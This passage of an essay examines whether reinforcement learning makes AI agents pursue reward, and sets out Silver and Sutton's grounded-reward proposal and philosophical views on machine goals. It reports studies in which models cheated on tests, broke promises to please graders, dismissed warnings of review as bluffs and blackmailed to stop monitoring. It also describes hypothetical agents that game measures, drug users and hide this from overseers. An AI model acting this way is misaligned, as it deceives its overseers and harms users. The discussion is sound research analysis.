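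Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked how orderly such unintended goals are. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, and gave 96 of them a second stage of training with its own target object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, scored how strongly it preferred each object, and used the scores to predict choices they had left out of the scoring. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of pairs.

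The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although most of these choices had never affected their reward. After the second stage, the agents also kept favouring features of their first target, even when those features were no longer rewarded. Looking only at the latest reward would lead us to misjudge these agents' goals.

### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents whose main aim is reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. When someone enjoys a pizza, the brain's reward strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby", and it strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them.

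Turner also imagined a robot that puts rubbish in a bin and gets its reward when a person presses a button. The robot might work out that if it pressed the button itself, this would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. If it cares about collecting rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone. People who avoid a drug because they expect to become addicted reason in much the same way.

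Turner considered the objection that because training selects agents for high reward, we should expect them to want it. He answered that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most animals and people pursue other things. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. In CoinRun's training levels, reward always came at the end of the level, so training also selected for reaching the end.

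This argument is most convincing for agents like the one with two signals, and less so for a program such as MuZero, which plans by predicting rewards and so represents them.

### Why a capable system might seek reward anyway

One critic complained that Turner's slogan blurred the learning algorithm's target, which is reward, with the trained policy's target, which may be something else. On that reading, Turner's argument doesn't conflict with "Reward is enough", since reward can drive the development of intelligence whether or not the resulting agent cares about it. Turner agreed that he had misread part of the 2021 paper.

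Other critics replied that a capable system will have a concept of reward. Turner had thought that an agent would form other motives long before it had one. Language models, however, learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it, so training could strengthen reward-focused reasoning from the start. In 2025 Turner withdrew that part of his argument and said that reward-seeking was more likely than he had thought in 2022, though he still didn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

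Reward-seeking might also win because it is useful everywhere. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from an AI safety organisation, calls it a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no further reasoning about why reward is useful. *Physics of RL* turns the idea into a toy model. Suppose a language model thinks about how it will be graded in 1% of its attempts, and that those attempts succeed 60% of the time, against 40% for the rest. Training can make grader-focused attempts more common, or it can improve the model's ordinary skill at the task. If training follows the slope of the average success rate, the two pressures are:

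towards thinking about the grader: 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.6 − 0.4) ≈ 0.002

towards ordinary skill: 0.99 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.24

On a single task, ordinary skill improves far faster than thinking about the grader. But suppose thinking about the grader carries over from one task to another and ordinary skill doesn't. Over 1,000 tasks, the pressure towards thinking about the grader then adds up to about 2, while the pressure towards each ordinary skill stays at 0.24. It is unknown whether real training has numbers like these, and some ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over between tasks.

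High reward wouldn't show which motive a model has. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that a coding model could seek reward for its own sake, or seek it so that developers will deploy it and it can pursue something else later. It could also have a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing a reward model. A model with any of these motives can get the maximum reward in training. Which one it ends up with may depend on what it learned from text before this training, or on which motive is simplest to represent. If the reward is flawed, a model with the motive its developer intended may get less reward than a model with any of the others.

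### What reward hacking teaches a model

Reward hacking does not by itself show that models want reward, because a model that has only learned to make tests pass would also cheat on tests. Turner therefore distinguishes finding an unintended solution from acting on the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in only a tiny fraction of some 33,000 trials. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which lets models edit both a program and its tests, similarly attributes reward hacking to a badly specified reward, without needing to assume deliberate deception.

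Even so, learning to cheat can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the language model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. The models that learned to cheat ended up cheating nearly every time. They also misbehaved more on other tests, which included opportunities to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and to frame a colleague.

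Jose and Stastny then added a statement to the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but in other situations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. Models earned their reward by cheating with or without the statement, so the reward alone can't explain what else they learned. The statement may not reliably help, since another group found no measurable benefit from it in the models it tested.

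Jose and Stastny tried to change models' beliefs about reward hacking before the models learned to cheat, by training them on about 56,000 invented documents that presented it as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The models came to describe reward hacking favourably, but after learning to cheat they misbehaved more than cheating models that had not seen the documents, with misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. What a model said about cheating therefore did not reliably predict how it would behave after learning to cheat.

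### Testing whether models follow the grader

A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy might learn that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and users like single ones, while the other learns the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it learned the grader likes, the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

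Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

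| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the striking change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The grader's influence on coding style also grew during training, while results on conflicts between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15.

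This is the best evidence so far that training by reward can make a model seek its grader's approval, but the trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Breaking the promise both finished the task and pleased the grader. Turner's test for a reward optimiser is stricter, because the model must reliably choose reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

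*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* comes closer to that test. The instructions called for either an odd or an even number, while a hint indicated that the grader rewarded the opposite. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even when warned that people would review its reasoning, and in some cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff. Its reasoning was so convoluted that the researchers couldn't tell whether reward was its final aim or a means to something else.

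In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported that o3 reasoned increasingly about grading and oversight over the course of its reinforcement learning. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which it mentioned that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no such tests. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout, so the habit doesn't seem to have come from being rewarded for cheating.

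Between that stage and the released o3, reasoning about grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts on a task about falsifying records, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible programming task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI's researchers couldn't yet say whether the larger drop meant better motives or reasoning that the model no longer wrote down. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions how they interpreted the transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research investigated a hacking incident that summer and found that the agents involved had taken a strong interest in how they were being scored.

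### Abilities without the goal

The CoinRun agent learned to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies because this led to reward, and it kept those abilities even when it ran past the coin. The 2021 hypothesis about abilities could therefore be true even if no trained system has reward as its goal. "Maximising reward" would then describe the training process rather than the agent's goal.

The conjecture that an agent will keep acquiring abilities is more vulnerable to the objection that trained agents may not pursue their reward. The pebble collector has to give up a reliable supply of pebbles from the beach before it can build a quarry. If training has only made it like walking along beaches, it may never try, however many pebbles a quarry would produce. An agent that did pursue its reward would have a reason to look further. It might build the quarry, or it might find it easier to deceive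 whoever counts the pebbles.

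## Rewards taken from the environment: the 2025 "era of experience" proposal

The pebble collector might gain by deceiving whoever counts the pebbles, because its reward depends on what that person believes. Many rewards for language models have the same weakness, since they depend on what people think of an answer when they read it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Silver and Sutton argued that such rewards also limit how good an agent can become. They proposed that agents learn mostly from the effects of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of those effects.

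They wrote the paper as a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, a book that Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, described as forthcoming from MIT Press. In their account of recent AI, programs such as AlphaZero discovered new strategies, but only in closed worlds with a clear score. Language models then learned a huge range of tasks from human text, but lost much of the ability to find things out for themselves. Silver and Sutton think future agents can have both strengths if they differ from the chatbots of 2025 in four ways:

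- They would learn from one long stream of experience, not from short, separate conversations. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep for months and accept a setback now for a better result later.
- They would act through instruments as well as text, for instance by operating a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory.
- Their rewards would come from the environment.
- They would plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and could learn ways of reasoning that don't resemble human language.

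### Judging an action by what it does

Silver and Sutton call the usual kind of reward "human prejudgement", because an expert scores what the agent proposes before anyone knows how it will turn out. A grounded reward measures what happened afterwards.

Suppose an agent recommends headache treatments. A doctor gives treatment A 8 points and treatment B 5, so an agent rewarded by the doctor's score will keep recommending A. But when patients rate their pain an hour after treatment, it has fallen by an average of 2 points with A and 4 with B. An agent rewarded for the fall in pain will learn to recommend B, even though the doctor scored it lower.

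A grounded reward can come from a person. The patient's report is grounded because it describes a consequence, whereas the doctor predicted one. The doctor's score would also be grounded if the doctor examined the patient the next day and scored the result.

Silver and Sutton think there is no shortage of such signals. Their list includes costs, error rates, profits, exam results, "likes", pain, income and energy consumption. An agent working on global warming could get a reward based on measured carbon dioxide, and one looking for stronger materials could use tensile strength from a simulator. The simulator is a weaker example because people build simulators from what they already know. An agent could find a material that looks strong only because of an error in the program.

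Silver and Sutton say that relying on human prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues. For example, when AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first suspected that its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. A reward based on their opinion of each move would have discouraged it. But "impenetrable" seems too strong, because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Raters' ability to recognise good answers still limits performance, but that limit may be well above their own skill at the task.

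### A reward that follows the user's wishes

In 2021 Silver, Sutton and their colleagues argued that almost any reward could produce intelligence in a rich enough environment. In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton repeat this more cautiously, writing that "there is an argument" that a single grounded signal may be enough. But they add that pursuing one signal doesn't appear to give people an AI they can steer. For example, an agent that always maximises its user's daily steps wouldn't help when the user wants to learn Spanish.

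Their solution has two levels. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number, the agent's reward. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise that reward. At the higher level, feedback from the user adjusts the network so that the reward better measures what the user wants.

One of their examples is a user who asks to get fitter, with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. They give no formula, but suppose the network computes a weighted sum:

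reward = a × (thousands of steps a day) + b × (hours of sleep) + c × (70 − resting heart rate)

The network starts with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.2. The agent can recommend three plans:

| Plan | Steps a day | Hours of sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gentle** | 8,000 | 8 | 66 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| **Moderate** | 12,000 | 7.5 | 62 | 21.1 | 21.4 |
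| **Punishing** | 20,000 | 6 | 68 | 26.4 | 17.0 |

The user starts on the gentle plan and rates it 6 out of 10. The agent then finds that the punishing plan earns more and switches to it. After two weeks the user is exhausted and rates it 2 out of 10. The network's weights must now change so that the punishing plan earns a lower reward than the gentle one. The punishing plan's reward minus the gentle plan's is 12a − 2b − 2c, which was +9.6 with the original weights. Setting a = 0.2, b = 2 and c = 0.5 makes it −2.6. The moderate plan now earns the most, so the agent recommends it, although the user has never tried it.

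The user gave two ratings while the tracker produced data all day, which is what Silver and Sutton mean when they say that a little human data can support a lot of autonomous learning. But many different weights would fit those two ratings. With a = 0.2, b = 3 and c = 0, the punishing plan would still earn less than the gentle one, and the gentle plan would earn the most (25.6, against 24.9 for the moderate plan). The agent would then return to the gentle plan and might never find out that the user would have preferred something harder.

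The proposal changes the 2021 position less than it first seems to. It keeps the claim that one reward can produce intelligence, and the agent still receives a single number. It drops the idea that a designer can fix the reward at the start and get a useful assistant. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that one could treat the user's feedback as the only real reward, and the network's output as an intrinsic reward that helps the agent earn it. That is close to the arrangement Singh and colleagues studied, with the user's satisfaction in place of fitness.

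The proposal also partly answers Vamplew and colleagues, who wanted agents to handle several objectives and changing priorities. But the agent in the fitness example learns only from the total, so a change in the weights causes it the same problem that a rise in fuel prices caused the self-driving car.

### Whether feedback keeps the agent safe

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that an agent that no longer reasons like a human may be harder to understand. They also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live, and it can notice when its behaviour is upsetting someone. People can also correct a bad reward gradually. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward before it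 used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Silver and Sutton also suggest that the time needed for physical experiments, such as drug trials, may slow AI that improves itself. This would do little to slow progress in mathematics or programming, where a computer can often check a result in seconds.

Steven Byrnes, who had criticised the 2021 paper for relying on one training signal, agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement learners. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the proposal's reward scheme would produce agents indifferent to whether people live or die.

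Much of Byrnes's case is that agents can game any of the measures. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, an agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose the tracker registers 40,000 steps this way while the user rests, sleeps for 8 hours and has a resting heart rate of 66. With the corrected weights, the reward is 8 + 16 + 2 = 26, compared with 21.4 for the moderate plan. If the user complains and the network reduces the weight on steps to zero, the moderate plan earns 19, but the agent could still get 26 by secretly drugging the user to sleep for 12 hours a night. Byrnes compares a choice among rewards built from 100 such signals to a "100-dimensional snake pit". Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every combination is dangerous.

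A defender can answer that the network needn't use a weighted sum and could learn that 40,000 steps with a resting pulse are fake. Silver made a broader reply in a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. If the system's overall goal is human well-being, he said, it will choose a different combination of signals once it causes people distress. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes responds that an agent could game the feedback too. It could pressure the user into giving good ratings, or change people so that they show fewer signs of distress.

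Byrnes accepts that correction works today. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent scored points by going round in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. Developers who see this can change the reward and retrain the agent. Byrnes expects this to keep working until agents plan well enough to foresee the correction. An agent that earns a reward of 26 a day from a tracker on a paint shaker then has a reason, under its current reward, to prevent the user from finding out. The dispute is therefore largely about timing, since Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on feedback arriving while people can still act on it.

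In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems. Byrnes thought that ordinary debugging would probably fix the dishonesty of models like o3, but that he, Silver and Sutton were all thinking of systems that rely far more on reinforcement learning. Another reader expected such fixes to work in every case people test, then eventually fail.

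Byrnes also thinks that giving up human data removes a source of good behaviour. A language model learns to write what people write, so it picks up much of their ordinary decency. A pure reinforcement learner that watches someone queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives it no motive to follow the custom. Most people want to follow such customs, which Byrnes attributes to innate social rewards that nobody yet knows how to program. He still thinks a suitable reward probably exists, because some people are both highly capable and kind.

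In the follow-up *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects these failures to return in future systems because developers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. Silver and Sutton's network might avoid part of this problem, since it could be a language model that understands why a paint shaker doesn't count as exercise. In his earlier post, Byrnes allows for a learned reward but predicts that systems would still game it, in different ways. Developers' trouble with reward models, which are also learned, supports his prediction so far.

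One remedy would be to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. The agent would have little reason to scheme for months, but it would also have no reason to make the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton consider a main advantage of their approach.

Byrnes shows that the proposal has no safeguard against a very capable agent. His prediction that such an agent would be ruthless is less certain, because it assumes that training makes the agent pursue the reward closely. Agents can learn other goals, as they did in CoinRun, but Byrnes replies that the errors in what an agent learns would cancel out the errors in its reward only by luck.

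### Slow results and second-hand knowledge

Grounded rewards often arrive late. Suppose an assistant has to choose between two ways of teaching Spanish, and each student takes one exam a year. If the better method adds 3 points on average but scores vary by about 10 points for other reasons, a standard trial needs about 175 students on each method to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An assistant with a single student would never get enough results, while a company with thousands of students could run the trial in a year, but only by pooling their results.

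Silver and Sutton propose learning from predictions in the meantime. A value function can estimate the eventual result before it arrives, and a world model can predict how a visit to the gym will affect the user's heart rate. These predictions speed up learning if they are accurate, but the agent has to wait for the real outcomes to check them. The designer could also use a faster measure, such as a weekly vocabulary quiz, though an agent can raise quiz scores by teaching only the words in the quiz.

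Another objection is that people get most of their knowledge from others. For example, people can learn to avoid a poisonous mushroom by being told about it, without having to eat one. Silver and Sutton see language and experience as compatible. They note that a dog learns entirely from experience, which includes human company. By the same reasoning, reading a book is an experience, and an agent could get a grounded reward for acting well on what it has read.

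Silver and Sutton object to agents that can't check what people tell them. In their example, an agent trained on expert opinion from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would need experiments to find a better explanation. Silver made a similar point in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, saying that a language model released in a world where people believed the Earth was flat would go on believing it if it could not interact with the real world.

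This is a good argument for letting models run experiments, but a weaker one against starting from human text. Text from a flat-earth society might mention that ships disappear hull first over the horizon, and a model that reasoned well could infer from this that the Earth is curved. With a telescope, it could also test that conclusion. Language models that started from human text have proved long-open conjectures, so starting there doesn't necessarily confine a system to what people already know. But their training also used rewards that don't depend on human opinion, as Silver and Sutton recommend.

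### From users' clicks to a "superlearner"

Some companies already train models on what users do. In September 2025 the makers of Cursor, a code editor, described how they trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. In their illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

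0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. This is a grounded reward in a modest sense. Pressing a key to accept some code shows that a programmer wanted it, but not that the code worked.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up usually records how an answer felt to read, before the user has acted on it, so Silver and Sutton could fairly call it closer to prejudgement than to a measured consequence. But their own scheme relies on users' satisfaction at the higher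 level, so it could encourage flattery too.

In *The Oak Architecture*, a talk at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Sutton outlined a design for an agent in which every part keeps learning. The name is usually written OaK, for "options and knowledge". Each learned weight has its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves after an error, and the agent learns the step sizes too.

The agent also builds its own abstractions in five steps. Suppose a robot's network develops a feature that is active when a door is open. The robot sets itself the subtask of making that feature active and learns an option for doing so, which is a policy together with a rule for when to stop. It then learns a model of the option's results, such as being able to enter the next room. Finally, it plans with that model, so it can treat "open the door" as a single step instead of hundreds of small movements.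 Each abstraction can help produce new features, which lead to new subtasks. The robot sets these subtasks for itself, but its main reward still comes from outside. Sutton presented OaK as a vision of how superintelligence could arise, and it is not yet a working system of that kind.

In January 2026, Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Its plans go further than the 2025 paper. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would acquire all its knowledge, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, from its own experience, with no pretraining. They are partners at Sequoia Capital, which has a financial stake in the company's success. Silver told WIRED that human data is "like a kind of fossil fuel", a shortcut that will run out,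 but that a system that learns for itself can go on forever.

The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). By September, Kahn reported, it had added six people it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat top human players at the video game *StarCraft II*. These announcements concern funding, computing and staff, so they don't show whether the approach works.

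If it works, it would be much better evidence for the 2021 conjecture than AlphaProof or DeepSeek-R1, which both began with human data. It would also test Byrnes's warning, because a superlearner would have no human writing to learn human decency from.

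## Whether an assigned reward can be the agent's own goal

The superlearner that Silver's company wants to build would take none of its knowledge from people, but people would still choose its reward. An enactivist would deny that earning this reward was the superlearner's own goal, however capable it became. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A goal is an agent's own only if its standard of success arises from the agent's own organisation.
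- Somebody or something outside the agent fixes its reward function.
- So maximising the reward is not the agent's own goal.

Sutton, following Dennett, could still say that the superlearner has a goal if treating it as having one helps people predict what it does. An enactivist can accept this use of the word. The dispute is about whether earning more reward is good for the agent or only for whoever chose the reward.

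### Reversing the sign

Suppose the kitchen robot gains 1 point for every minute the kitchen is clean and loses 1 for every minute it is dirty. With a discount factor of 0.9 a minute, a kitchen that stays clean is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, and one that stays dirty is worth −10. If an engineer reverses the sign of every reward, these values swap, and the robot learns to make the kitchen dirty, for example by smearing jam on the worktops. The learning algorithm runs as before. The robot's wiring and battery also work just as well, because they never depended on the state of the kitchen.

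Froese and Ziemke used this kind of reversal to argue against installed value systems, and it works against any reward function that has no bearing on the machine's upkeep. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) write in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that two agents in the same physical world may have different reward functions without either being more accurate than the other.

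The robot with the jam is making a mistake only by the standard of the people who use the kitchen, but a bacterium can make a mistake by the standard of its own metabolism. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains that because a bacterium produces itself, some chemicals are good for it and others are bad. Nutrients feed its metabolism, while poisons break down its membrane or its network of reactions. If a biologist rewired its sensors so that it swam towards a poison, its behaviour would reverse, as the robot's did, but the poison would still dissolve it.

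Many human goals seem to fail this test too. A historian who came to hate the book she was writing would live just as long as if she still loved it. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that a person is a self-sustaining network of habits as well as a living body. Their example is their own wish to write a good paper about GPT, which rests on an identity as a philosopher that they maintain through daily activity. If the historian dropped her book, her body would be fine, but she would lose part of the life she had built.

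This answer accounts for the historian's case, but it also weakens the link between goals and metabolism. If self-sustaining habits can be the source of a goal, a machine might have goals of its own without being alive.

### Wanting as a kind of learning

One objection to the premise that an agent's own goals must arise from its organisation is that wanting something takes much less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held view is that wanting tea is being disposed to do what you think will get you some. The philosopher Warren Quinn tested this view with an imaginary man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason. He has the disposition, but it sounds wrong to say that he wants the radios on.

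In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argued that desire is a kind of learning from reward, because the dopamine system that drives this learning also causes the actions, pleasures and thoughts that we associate with desire. He and Nomy Arpaly developed the theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their account, to want something for its own sake is "to constitute" it "as a reward", and a reward is whatever triggers the right sort of learning.

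Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer whose partner smiles when he steps back as she approaches. If Juan's brain responds with a signal that makes him more likely to step back next time, then he wants her smile, or the approval behind it. This is true whether he inherited his liking for approval or learned it from his mother.

A review of the 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that, on this theory, neither a push to act nor a feeling of pleasure is essential to desire. That matters for machines, which may feel nothing. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* supports separating desire from pleasure with a 1991 study of people addicted to heroin. They would press a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine so small that they rated it worthless, but they would not do so for salt water.

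Tan then applies the theory to actor-critic learners. These have one part, the actor, that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates value and sends an error signal when results are better or worse than expected. Tan argues that such a program can represent something as a reward, and so can plausibly have desires.

Schroeder's theory has the strange consequence that a creature that could neither move nor feel could want sunny days, as long as representations of sunshine drove the right kind of learning in it. Another review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder conflates two senses of "reward". In the ordinary sense, a reward is something you deserve or at least have knowingly worked for, while in learning theory it is whatever strengthens behaviour. We can learn about desire from a discovery about reinforcement only if these are the same thing.

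Applying the theory to a trained machine also raises the question of which part has the desire. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a separate program compared each of the model's answers with the known correct one. If desiring a correct answer means using a representation of correctness to drive learning, that representation belongs more plausibly to the checking program than to the model.

In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) revises the theory so that desire depends on what the brain expects to be rewarding, rather than on what it treats as a reward once it arrives. He describes Marge, who expects to hate frogs' legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she wanted them all along, but Pober argues that she begins to want them only after she has tasted them.

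In a machine, that expectation is the value estimate, which belongs to the learner, not the checker. It can differ from the reward the designer chose, as it did in CoinRun, where the agent had come to expect reward at the end of the level. On Pober's theory, the agent wanted to be there. A model trained with GRPO has no value estimate, so it's unclear where its desires would be.

Even if a robot has desires, an enactivist can deny that they are its own. We similarly say that an addict craves a drug but doesn't really want it. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* applies this distinction to machines. Many philosophers who think that a good life consists in getting what you want count only "genuine" desires, which exclude compulsions. If genuine desires require conscious experience, for example, a machine that isn't conscious could have desires but no genuine ones. The reward theory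 therefore gives us good reason to doubt that desire needs a metabolism, but weaker reason to think that every desire is the agent's own in the enactivist's sense.

### Goals that come from a history of learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that a machine's goals come from its past. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action. A bird that enjoys red pellets learns to peck whenever its visual system is in the state that goes with red pellets. For Dretske, the pecking is an action because learning connected it to that state, and did so because the state indicates red pellets.

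Butlin objects that this would make an agent of AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when it was in the state that goes with pandas, but it wasn't after anything. He therefore adds a condition. The learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how an output leads to later reward by changing what the system encounters next. This produces the following verdicts:

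| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **AlexNet** | No | Its answers don't affect which photograph comes next |
| **DeepMind's 2015 Atari program** | Yes | It learns which moves lead to points later |
| **The same program after training stops** | Yes | Past learning still explains its moves |
| **A copy trained to imitate its moves** | No | The copy learned to match outputs, not from their effects |
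| **A planner given a finished model** | No | It doesn't learn |
| **A language model that has only learned to predict text** | No | In training, its predictions don't affect its later inputs |

Butlin draws on a standard account of biological function. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, a reinforcement learner repeats an action because it led to reward, so an action that leads to none is a failure. Unlike the heart, the learner has a goal as well as a function, because the information it stores about the effects of its actions shapes how it later interacts with its surroundings.

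In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that plan by searching ahead with a model of their environment may also act for reasons. MuZero seems to fit that description, since it makes a move partly because of what it predicts will follow.

On this account, if an engineer reverses the sign of the reward for a robot that has cleaned for a year, the robot will still start cleaning the next morning, because its behavior comes from what it learned over that year. The robot acquires its goal through learning, so the goal will change only as new learning replaces the old.

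On Butlin's view, two systems with identical behaviour can differ in whether they have goals. A small model that had only imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning would not be an agent, while R1 probably would, even if they wrote the same answers. Some people will find this odd, but Butlin accepts this kind of result. He sets aside the 2009 account of agency by Barandiaran and his colleagues because it is more specifically about biology, so he offers an alternative to enactivism rather than a refutation. An enactivist can agree that the robot's history explains why it cleans and still ask why a clean kitchen should matter to the robot.

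### Whether evolution is any different

The other premise, that something outside the agent fixes its reward, depends on what "outside" means. Rusanen and colleagues call the reward function a property of the organism that is external to the agent only in a technical sense, and a squirrel's hunger is external in that sense too. To distinguish robots from squirrels, the premise has to be about who or what determined that something would be rewarding.

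The parity objection is that if a robot's goal isn't its own because it came from outside, then a squirrel's goal of getting nuts isn't its own either. The squirrel inherited its liking for nuts through evolution rather than choosing it, much as Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures inherited their standards of good and bad.

Enactivists answer that whether a goal is the agent's own does not depend on where the goal came from. A squirrel's survival depends on its eating, whatever gave it an appetite. Philosophers sometimes imagine a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that the replica would not be an agent at first, because it has no history of learning. On the enactivist view, eating would be good for the replica from its first minute, because it would need food.

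This answer is strong for hunger but weaker for other things animals want. Shepherds bred border collies to herd, so people chose what these dogs would find rewarding. A collie kept as a pet in a flat can go its whole life without seeing a sheep and come to no harm. Most people who have watched a collie work would say that it wants to herd, and that the wish is the dog's own. An enactivist could appeal to the dog's habits, as Barandiaran and Almendros do for people, but a puppy shows the urge to herd before it has had time to form habits around it.

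A machine's survival can also depend on its reward. People throw away a cleaning robot that doesn't clean, and companies retire language models that customers dislike. Enactivists reply that someone else decides whether the machine survives. A newborn baby also depends on other people's decisions, since it can't get milk unless someone brings it. But the baby's body turns the milk into more of itself, while the robot's owner has to do all its repairs.

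After these replies, the enactivist argument depends on whether the system keeps itself going and whether the reward is related to that, and no longer on where the reward came from. A system with an assigned reward could in principle meet both conditions.

### Three kinds of reward that might escape

Homeostatic rewards come closest to being the agent's own goal, because they track the state of its body. If a robot fell apart without power, a reward for draining its battery would be wrong for that robot and not just different, just as the rewired sensors were wrong for the bacterium. But the reward would be wrong because the robot's body was fragile, so adding a homeostatic formula to a sturdy robot doesn't make the goal its own. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a split among enactivists over how much a body has to do. Strict enactivists require a metabolism that produces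 the system's own parts, while others would accept artificial forms of self-maintenance. Engineers can ignore the split, since monitoring its own condition may make a robot more robust either way.

The same objection applies to intrinsic rewards, because the designer chooses those too. If a designer reversed the sign of a reward for learning progress, the robot would avoid learning and would keep running just as long as before.

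Grounded rewards come from measured effects in the world, so they are harder to mistake for someone's opinion. But a person still decides that steps walked or exam results should count, and in Silver and Sutton's scheme the user's feedback keeps changing what counts. This feedback makes the agent more useful to the user, but it doesn't give the agent any more of a stake in the result.

### Language models as talking libraries

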